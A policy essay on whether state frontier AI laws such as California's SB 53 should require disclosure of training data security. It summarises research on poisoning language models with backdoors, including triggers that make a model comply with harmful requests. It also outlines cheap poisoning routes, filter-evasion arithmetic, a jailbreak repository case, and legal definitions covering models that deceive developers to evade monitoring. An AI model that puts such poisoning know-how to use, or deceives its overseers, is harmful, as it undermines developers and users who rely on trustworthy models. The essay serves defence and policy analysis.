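# Should Frontier AI Transparency Laws Require Disclosure of Training Data Security?

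## What training data security is, and what a disclosure law would ask

Training data security is the set of measures that protect an AI model's training data, the suppliers of that data and the tools that process it from tampering, or that detect tampering afterwards. It matters because a modern AI model gets its behaviour from training. A program processes an enormous collection of text, images and code and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Someone who can change the collection may therefore be able to change the weights, and so the model's behaviour, without direct access to the model.

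In data poisoning, an attacker places material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code for everyone except the customers whose files contain a particular phrase. Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor because the testers would not know the phrase.

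California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), groups the laws' provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their security provisions deal mainly with theft. California's law, for example, covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). But a model can also go wrong because of what it learned, and rules about stolen weights don't address that. Should the laws also require developers to disclose how they protect their training data?

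### Integrity and confidentiality

Information security specialists distinguish confidentiality from integrity. Confidentiality means that nobody has seen or stolen data or a model without permission, so an intruder who copies a model's weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or model. Adding a backdoor breaches integrity even if no files leave the company.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that governments and industry have neglected integrity. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering. Some measures, such as strict limits on who can open a storage system, help prevent both. But someone who poisons a public web page never enters the developer's network, so protecting the weights from theft does not stop that attack.

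### How developers build a frontier model, and where someone could tamper with it

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage is most vulnerable to a different kind of attacker. The attacker may be an outsider with no access to the company, a supplier (or someone who has broken into one), or an insider.

Developers begin by collecting huge amounts of data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text alone for GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's recent models. The text comes from the public web, from data that other organisations license or share, from people paid to write and rate answers, and from other models, whose output is called synthetic data. Developers get some of the web text from ready-made collections. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 names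 Common Crawl, a repository of crawled web pages, and datasets on the platforms GitHub and Hugging Face.

Outsiders have the best chance of tampering with training data when it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies, describes two cheap techniques from 2023 research. The first exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put new content at the old address, which developers then download in place of the original. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the image dataset COYO-700M. The second technique exploits the known schedule on which Wikipedia publishes copies of itself twice a month. An attacker who edits pages just before they are copied can get malicious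 text into the copy before other editors undo the change. Attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, according to an estimate in the guidance.

Outsiders do work blind, however. They cannot tell whether their text will survive filtering, or whether the developer will choose it for training.

Filtering is the next stage. OpenAI reports quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering in its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, and Anthropic reports deduplication and classification in the system card released with *Claude Fable 5*. These filters may catch some poisoned data, but an insider could replace a filter with a weaker one or corrupt the data used to train the original. Just reading the code would show an insider what gets through.

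Pretraining is the next and largest stage. Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process the filtered data for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that still needs refinement. The data is now inside the company, so tampering requires an insider or an intruder, who might alter the stored datasets or replace the saved weights with those of a poisoned model trained elsewhere.

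Post-training shapes the base model's behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human raters prefer and for correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Some of this material comes from outside firms, which makes post-training the natural place for a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches a developer through something it obtains from others. A dishonest employee of a data vendor, or a hacker in its systems, could slip samples into a delivery. A tampered software package could do similar damage at any stage. Banerjee and Aarne see insiders as the main threat to post-training. They think developers probably vet these datasets less strictly than web data, because they worry more about strangers than about colleagues, but they have no measurements to support this. Where a developer trains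 on user feedback, a group of outsiders could also coax bad answers out of the model and then click "thumbs up".

Synthetic data comes from a model, and a backdoor or bias in that model can pass to the model trained on its output, sometimes through text that looks harmless. Researchers have shown that a model can pick up another model's trait from output on unrelated subjects, though only if both descend from the same base model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model used in-house for AI research could also poison the training data of its successors.

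### Practices that a law might cover

The closest thing to an official checklist is guidance that the NSA wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is not binding, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI. According to CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), it is meant for the defence industry, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Some of the advice does not suit frontier developers. The agencies recommend against web-crawled data for any organisation that lacks the resources to check it, but nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand.

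Still, the guidance has passages for the builders of large models too. Together with Banerjee and Aarne and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary, it yields eight practices that a law could plausibly name:

- Provenance records log where each piece of data came from, when the developer obtained it and how it changed afterwards. The NSA and its partners want a signed log that accepts only additions, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. The UK government gives the practical reason: developers will probably discover poisoned public data after training, if at all, and a record of web address and date lets them check whether a reported attack reached their own datasets.
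- Access control limits who can change the data and the code that processes it. Banerjee and Aarne add that more than one person should have to approve a change to a dataset.
- Hashing gives each file a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the file. The compilers of a dataset can attach the codes, and a developer can discard every download that fails the check, which defeats the purchase of expired domains. It does nothing for a freshly crawled page, because no trusted original exists.
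- Vendor checks establish whether suppliers of data and models protect what they sell. The agencies suggest a formal certificate that the product is free from known compromised data. The word "known" leaves a large gap, and Banerjee and Aarne think that vendors still lack a credible way to prove more.
- Filtering removes suspicious material before training. One variant accepts an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. The agencies concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods at the scale of the web.
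- Tests of the filters measure whether they work. A developer can plant samples that it knows to be malicious and count how many the filter catches.
- Tests of the finished model look for backdoors, either by trying many prompts or by examining the weights and the activity inside the model. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that prompts alone will find a backdoor.
- A response plan settles what happens after a discovery: who investigates, whom the developer tells, and whether a clean earlier version exists. The agencies advise developers to abort a training run if the data store fails its integrity check. If poison has already entered during pretraining and later training cannot remove it, the developer may have to start the run again, at ruinous cost.

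### Who would receive a disclosure, and how much it would contain

A disclosure law has to specify who receives the information. The public is the widest audience and includes competitors and attackers as well as customers, journalists and outside researchers. A regulator can receive confidential filings and ask follow-up questions, if it has staff who understand the answers. Under California's law, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain powers to check their claims. An independent auditor, the third possible audience, can inspect systems and records directly and report a conclusion without the details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous audits of this kind at the leading AI companies.

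The law also has to fix the depth of the disclosure. A developer might state only that a practice exists, or explain how it works, or report how well it performs. For two of the practices above, the difference would look roughly like this:

| What the developer discloses | Filtering | Vendor checks |
|---|---|---|
| That the practice exists | It screens training data for poisoned text | It reviews the security of its data suppliers |
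| How the practice works | Which filters it runs, at which stage, and what they look for | Which questions it asks, what the contracts demand, who inspects |
| How well the practice performs | Share of planted samples caught, and share of good data lost | Share of suppliers reviewed, failures found, time taken to fix them |

A disclosure that covers only the first row can leave out a great deal, as a calculation by Banerjee and Aarne shows. They start from an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, and assume that the same amount would work on a far larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, about 250,000 documents or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter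 catches 99%, about 25,000 documents would be enough. A developer using either filter could truthfully write that it filters its data. The calculation also assumes that the filters never remove clean text. Real filters remove some, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

A disclosure law can require different levels of detail for different audiences. Charnock and colleagues, who write about the models that developers use internally, would give the public high-level summaries and keep sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. The information they would ask for ranges from which safeguards a developer has in place to how it has stress-tested them. The same split has an added benefit for training data, because attackers want to know how a filter is designed, and Banerjee and Aarne count keeping that design secret among the defences.

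Supporters of public disclosure want developers to publish their training data security practices alongside their other risk management practices, so that anyone can compare and criticise them. Supporters of confidential disclosure want developers to give the details to a regulator or an auditor, and the public a summary at most. Others would rely on voluntary standards instead of creating a new duty. Banerjee and Aarne want such standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but they would add government-led attack exercises that could become compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts.

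## One experiment and two incidents: how training data can be compromised

A disclosure duty requires effort from developers and perhaps makes them give up some secrecy, so the case for one depends partly on how real the threat to training data is. The best evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in which researchers poisoned their own models. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, mainly a doubtful claim about a Chinese model and a break-in at a company that sells training data.

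### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The study came from a team at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If attacks required that percentage, large models would be fairly safe, because 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens is 10 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant.

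They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. (Parameters are mostly weights, and their number measures a model's size.) Each model normally received 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. To separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

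Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Anthropic suggests that someone could exploit such a backdoor by putting the trigger on a website, so that models become useless when they read it. The researchers tested each model on 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, meaning how improbable each token was. A rise of 50 is enough to make the text visibly worse.

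| Poisoned documents | Share of the data, 600-million-parameter model | Share of the data, 13-billion-parameter model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.000065% | No reliable backdoor at any size |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Backdoor at every size |
| 500 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | Backdoor at every size, earlier in training |

The shares in the middle row are the study's own. The others follow from its average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

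With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 at all four model sizes. The number of poisoned documents seems to have mattered more than their share of the training data. In the smallest model, 100 documents failed although they made up 0.0014% of the data, while in the largest, 250 documents worked at a share almost nine times smaller. The timing also supports this. The gibberish appeared about a quarter of the way through training with 500 documents and around the middle or later with 250, so in both cases the models had read between 100 and 200 poisoned documents by then. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text.

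The team also tried a subtler effect than gibberish. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the share of poisoned text between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The attack needed somewhat more samples when many appeared close together. On eight standard tests of ability, one of the poisoned Pythia models scored within a percentage point of the clean one, so a developer who looked only at test scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

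### Fine-tuning, and whether a backdoor lasts

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests, using poisoned examples that taught it to comply when the trigger followed the request. Varying the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of the harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it.

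They repeated the work on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the German backdoor succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The harmful version needed more poisoned examples than it had with Llama. Souly and colleagues could not find out why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service works.

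These numbers are small enough to concern anyone who buys post-training data, because a single vendor delivery could easily contain 100 bad examples.

Further training can weaken a backdoor, however. When the researchers kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but with only three such comparisons, the researchers would not say what caused the difference. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. The researchers also imitated safety training by showing the models German questions with English answers, which directly countered the backdoor. Two thousand of these examples almost entirely removed it from Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 greatly weakened the backdoor but did not fully remove it.

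That is encouraging, but frontier models go through much more post-training than the team tested. The team used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, but not the reinforcement learning that developers add afterward. Earlier results conflict, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that trigger gibberish survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while backdoors that bypass safety rules mostly disappeared. Hubinger and colleagues, also in 2024, found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they had inserted theirs after pretraining.

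### What the experiment leaves open

The pretraining backdoors in this study made models produce gibberish or German, neither of which is dangerous. The researchers chose these outputs for a practical reason. Gibberish can be detected immediately, while a backdoor against refusals can't be detected until after safety training, because a base model hasn't learned to refuse anything and will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. But Anthropic points out that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules than to make it produce nonsense, so 250 documents may be too few for an attack that somebody would want to carry out. The Llama result doesn't settle this, because the attacker in that experiment could write directly into the fine-tuning data.

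The models were also small by the standards of 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 38 times as many as the largest model in the experiment was trained on. Anthropic says it does not know how far the trend holds.

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the datasets themselves. A real attacker would need a crawler to collect the documents and filters to let them through, and a quality filter should remove pages that end in random characters. Anthropic argues that getting poisoned pages into the training data was always the attacker's main problem. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer, so learning that 250 documents suffice helps them less than it might seem. Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish.

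Before the experiment, a developer could reasonably suppose that trillions of good tokens would dilute a few hundred bad documents enough to make them harmless. At the sizes tested, dilution did not protect the models, so developers have to keep poisoned documents out of the training data or deal with them through later training and testing.

### How good a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne built their filter calculation, which concerns a model with 5 trillion parameters, on this result. If 250 documents have to reach the model and a filter catches a share *r* of the poison, the attacker must plant

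250 ÷ (1 − *r*) documents.

That is how they get 250,000 documents for a 99.9% filter. They assume 1,150 tokens per document, fewer than the study's 1,680. With the study's figure, the attacker needs 420 million tokens instead of 287 million, or 0.00042% of the training data instead of 0.00029%. The number of documents stays the same, and getting enough of them past a filter that misses one poisoned document in a thousand is still a large but not unrealistic task.

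The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that 250 documents would still be enough at this scale. The experiment covered a 22-fold range of model sizes, and the calculation extrapolates another 385-fold beyond the largest. If the number of documents needed grew in proportion to the data instead, the attacker would have to get about 96,000 documents into the model, and to plant about 96 million to get that many past the filter. Those 96 million would contain some 110 billion tokens, or 0.11% of the data, which would put the attack out of reach for nearly everyone. The experiment gives some reason to expect the number needed to be closer to 250 than to 96,000, but no one has published a test at anything like 100 trillion tokens.

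The formula also assumes that every poisoned document has the same small chance of getting through the filter. Real filters look for particular features. If an attacker's documents resemble one another, a filter will probably catch nearly all of them or hardly any, and an average catch rate of 99.9% gives little indication of which. As long as the filter's design stays secret, the attacker has to guess whether the documents will get through. An auditor who wanted a meaningful catch rate would have to test the filter on several kinds of poison, including kinds the developer had not prepared for. Banerjee and Aarne cite examples of poisoned data that passes screening, and later work, including studies from October and November 2026, found more harmful data that screening misses.

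### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening. Their example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories on GitHub, DeepSeek trained R1 on that text, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. If this is right, one outsider working alone has poisoned a leading company's model, which the laboratory study did not attempt.

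In *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post from February 2025, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator describe a GitHub repository of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules, for more than 25 models. In January 2025 it turned out that R1 would drop its rules if a user told it to research what Pliny says about "liberating" models and then to liberate itself. Because R1 did this without a connection to the web, Figueroa and Pliny conclude that it must have learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training. They add that Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, had suggested in July 2024 that someone could plant text in this way and that the effect would take about six months to appear.

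R1 was quite plausibly trained on Pliny's work. Developers often train on public code, and a model that responds to a person's name without looking it up was probably trained on text containing that name. But that text could have been social media posts, articles about jailbreaks or other people's copies of the prompts. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and they cite no confirmation from the company.

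The evidence that the repository caused the behaviour is weaker. The prompt explicitly asks R1 to free itself from its rules, so it is itself a jailbreak and might have worked on a model that had never seen the repository. A simple test would be to replace Pliny's name in the prompt with an invented one. If R1 still obeyed, the repository would have little to do with it. The post does not report such a test or say how often the original prompt worked.

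Pliny's intent is just as uncertain. People publish jailbreaks so that others can use them, and the post contains no evidence that Pliny wrote these to change R1. Romano's prediction fits the dates, but he said only that somebody could do this, which doesn't show that it happened.

DeepSeek probably trained R1 on public text about jailbreaks, which may have made the model easier to jailbreak. That would be a filtering failure, and a developer should want to know about it. But the case is weak evidence that outsiders can deliberately poison a frontier model, and Banerjee and Aarne claim more than their source supports when they write that Pliny successfully backdoored R1.

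DeepSeek could clear up much of this. If it kept provenance records, it could check whether the repository was in R1's training data and when it was collected. It could then repeat the later stages of training without the repository to see whether including it had affected the model. Outsiders can do neither, so a claim from early 2025 can still circulate as an established fact.

### LiteLLM and the breach at Mercor

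The second incident is much better documented, but the evidence shows an attempt to steal credentials, not training data. LiteLLM is a free software package for connecting applications to AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They contained code that searched a computer for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials and sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

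LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, a tool it used to scan its own software for security problems. In an account it describes as preliminary, LiteLLM says the attackers probably used stolen credentials to publish the packages directly, bypassing the normal release process. The attack exposed customers whose systems installed the latest version during that window, but not those who had fixed the exact version of every package they used. Some of the exposed customers may never have chosen LiteLLM, because other packages install it automatically.

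One of the victims was Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor confirmed the incident to Nolan and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, also reports the confirmation, and both articles say Mercor had called in outside forensic investigators.

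This supply-chain compromise had unusually many steps. A flaw in a security scanner led to the compromise of a software package, which let criminals break into a data vendor that sells to several of the leading AI developers. A developer with excellent security could still have bought data from that vendor.

It is much less clear what the criminals did once they were inside. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data. Smalley reports that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reports as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to show internal messages and support tickets, as well as videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor did not answer either journalist's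 questions about the gang's claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What it would breach |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers tampered with LiteLLM | LiteLLM confirms it | Integrity of a software package |
| The attack affected Mercor | Mercor confirms it | Security of a data vendor |
| Lapsus$ copied Mercor's data | The gang claims it and has published samples | Confidentiality |
| Someone copied customers' datasets | Unconfirmed reports | Confidentiality |
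| Someone changed training data | Neither Nolan nor Smalley reports it | Integrity of training data |

The last row concerns data poisoning, and it is empty. The malicious code was built to steal credentials, and Lapsus$ makes its money by threatening to publish what it has stolen. An extortion gang has little to gain from slipping bad examples into a dataset about, say, contract law. Banerjee and Aarne exclude financially motivated criminals from their list of likely attackers because theft and ransom pay better and poisoning is harder.

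Still, stolen credentials often let an intruder change files as well as read them. Whether they did at Mercor depends on what each account was allowed to do, which the company has not described in either report. Intruders also pass their access to others. According to Nolan, TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, has announced that it wants to work with other gangs and divide the victims among them. A foreign intelligence service could buy access just as an extortionist could. In the fine-tuning experiments, 50 to 100 examples were often enough, and a change that small would be easy to overlook in a large delivery.

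Mercor's customers could check for such a change in files they received before 24 March if they had stored hashes of those files. For data that Mercor produced while intruders may have had access, no trusted original exists, so customers would have to review the examples themselves or do without them. Neither journalist reports whether any customer took any of these steps.

A company spokesman said that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating the incident, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but the article still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. By then Mercor was in talks with investors at twice its earlier valuation. The remaining customers may have checked their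 data and found nothing wrong, or they may only have satisfied themselves that Mercor had fixed the security flaw. People who use the resulting models cannot tell which, and Anthropic declined to comment on the incident.

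## California, New York and Illinois: frontier laws that name model weights

California's frontier AI law was already in force when criminals broke into the data vendor Mercor in March 2026. Based on what journalists reported about the break-in, the law would not have required Mercor's customers to tell the state whether they had checked their training data. It makes developers publish a good deal about catastrophic risk, but the only security practices they must describe are those that protect model weights. New York and Illinois have copied that requirement word for word.

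### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law applies to frontier developers, anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. All frontier developers have some duties, but only large frontier developers can be fined. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

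A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. This is defined narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A backdoor that set off an autonomous attack on a power grid might meet this definition, but one that made a model write faulty code for a few companies usually would not.

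The framework has to cover ten topics, none of which is training data: how the developer uses recognised standards, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards when a model may reach those thresholds, reviews the safeguards before release, uses outside assessors, updates the framework, secures its model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, handles internal governance, and manages the risks of models it uses internally.

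Two of the topics come close to covering the integrity of training data. If NIST wrote a standard for it, as Banerjee and Aarne want, a developer's account of how it uses standards might have to mention that standard. The other topic is safeguards, but the law ties these to the assessment of dangerous capabilities. A poisoned model may follow an attacker's instructions without being any more capable than a clean one, so a test of whether it can help to build a weapon would not reveal the poisoning.

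Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and contact details. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, and none of it has to concern the data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

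Under SB 53, developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. But the law does not require them to send the full text to anyone. If the legislature added training data to the ten topics, a developer could therefore publish the fact that it filters its data and redact nearly everything else.

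The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A large frontier developer can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine.

### Where the weights clause came from

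SB 53 succeeds SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity safeguards before training began, as well as outside audits. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study the matter. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, and SB 53 puts some of its recommendations into law.

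The experts treated training data and security as separate subjects. Under data acquisition, they wanted developers to be open about whether they get data by crawling the web, buying it from vendors or paying people to produce it, partly because this affects whether somebody could poison the data. Under security practices, they wanted developers to be open about how well they can stop insiders and outsiders from taking unreleased model weights.

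The legislature adopted the experts' recommendation on security but not the one on data acquisition. The experts had written about theft, but SB 53 goes further and requires a large frontier developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Transfer breaches confidentiality and modification breaches integrity, so the law covers tampering, at least with the weights themselves. Legislators may have thought that AB 2013, an existing California law on describing training data, already dealt with data acquisition. The experts knew of that law and still thought that developers should disclose more about how they acquire data.

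### Whether poisoned data counts as unauthorised modification

An insider who replaces a saved model with a poisoned copy has clearly modified its weights without permission. It is harder to say whether the clause also covers someone who poisons the training data but never touches the weights.

There is a reasonable argument that SB 53's language on modifying model weights covers data poisoning. The law defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts, and data poisoning aims to make training adjust those numbers differently. Its rule for counting arithmetic operations also treats training as a form of modification, referring to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If fine-tuning modifies a model, someone who slips bad examples into the fine-tuning data has caused a modification that the developer never agreed to. The term "external parties" is broad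 enough to include a dishonest employee of a data vendor. SB 53 also provides that it should be construed liberally to achieve its purposes, and a backdoor is just as dangerous whether it entered through a file of weights or a file of text.

The case against begins with the word "unauthorized", because the developer starts the training run and its own software makes every change to the weights. An attacker who poisons the data deceives the developer about what it is training on, but the developer still authorised the training. The passage about fine-tuning refers to modifications that "the developer applies", which fits this reading better. When an attacker plants text on the web before pretraining, the developer has no trained weights to secure yet.

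The legislative history supports the same reading. Legislators had a report that mentioned poisoning, but they wrote a clause about weights. People involved with these laws seem to understand it as a rule about protecting the model itself. The Assembly committee summarised it as safeguards against unauthorised access to the weights or modification of them. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor of New York's law describes its identical clause as a duty to use cybersecurity "to prevent model theft". If poisoned data counted, the clause would also cover every website that a developer crawls, which is a very broad reading of a few words that never mention data.

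For pretraining data, the case against is clearly stronger. The question is closer for post-training data, because trained weights already exist and the attacker's examples change them, but a developer that described only how it stores and guards its weights would still have a good defence. Even winning the argument would achieve little. SB 53 does not specify how much a developer must write about its security practices, so a single sentence on data integrity would probably be enough.

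### Whether a developer must report a poisoned dataset

SB 53 also requires frontier developers of any size to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Suppose that, a month before a release, a developer finds 200 examples in a vendor's delivery that somebody wrote to create a backdoor. Nobody has been hurt. The law has four definitions of a critical safety incident:

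| Critical safety incident | Does the poisoned dataset qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No. Even if poisoning counts as modification, there is no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No. There is no harm |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No. There is no injury |
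| A frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not on the dataset alone. Possibly, if a model has already trained on it |

Only the definition about deception can apply before somebody gets hurt, and it concerns a model's behaviour. If the developer finds the poisoned examples before using them, there is no such behaviour to report. If a model has already trained on them, whether the definition applies depends on what the backdoor does. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code for certain customers harms those customers but does not evade the developer's own monitoring. A backdoor that makes the model hide its actions from that monitoring during everyday work inside the company might qualify, if it also shows a materially greater catastrophic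 risk.

Even then, the exception for tests could excuse the developer. Deception does not count as a critical safety incident if it appears in a test designed to elicit it, and a team that looks for backdoors will usually find them in tests it designed to trigger them. A stricter rule gives developers 24 hours to alert the authorities to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

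So the developer in this case can delete the examples and tell nobody. This is a problem because the vendor may have sold similar data to other developers, who would receive no warning. Confidentiality is a poor reason to exclude such discoveries from reporting, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services may publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

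Legislators in both California and New York had considered wider definitions of a safety incident. In California, an amendment made in response to the bill's opponents limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly committee. New York's legislature first passed a wider definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Under that version, a "safety incident" included the critical failure of any technical or administrative control, if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A poisoned dataset that got past the filters and into a frontier model could have met that test even if it hurt no one, but one that the filters caught would not have, because the controls had worked. New York replaced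 this definition before the law took effect, and now uses the same four definitions as California.

The state might also hear of poisoning from employees. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet. But the committee reports that amendments removed this protection for contractors. Outside experts write and rate much of the data for post-training, so some of the people best placed to notice a suspicious batch are not covered.

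### Why a binding framework favours vague promises

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its own safety framework, where previously it risked little beyond embarrassment. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research organisation METR, points out that this includes promises about security practices. Outsiders therefore have good reason to take a framework seriously, though the developer's lawyers also have good reason to remove commitments from it.

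A developer that describes its training data security in detail takes on more legal risk than one that describes it vaguely, even though its data may be much safer. For example, one developer might write that it checks the hash of every vendor delivery, and that every three months it plants malicious samples to confirm that its filters catch at least 99% of them. Another might write that it takes appropriate measures to protect the integrity of its data. If both skip a test one quarter, the first has broken its framework and the second almost certainly has not. A developer that writes nothing about training data takes on none of this risk, because the law does not require it to address the subject.

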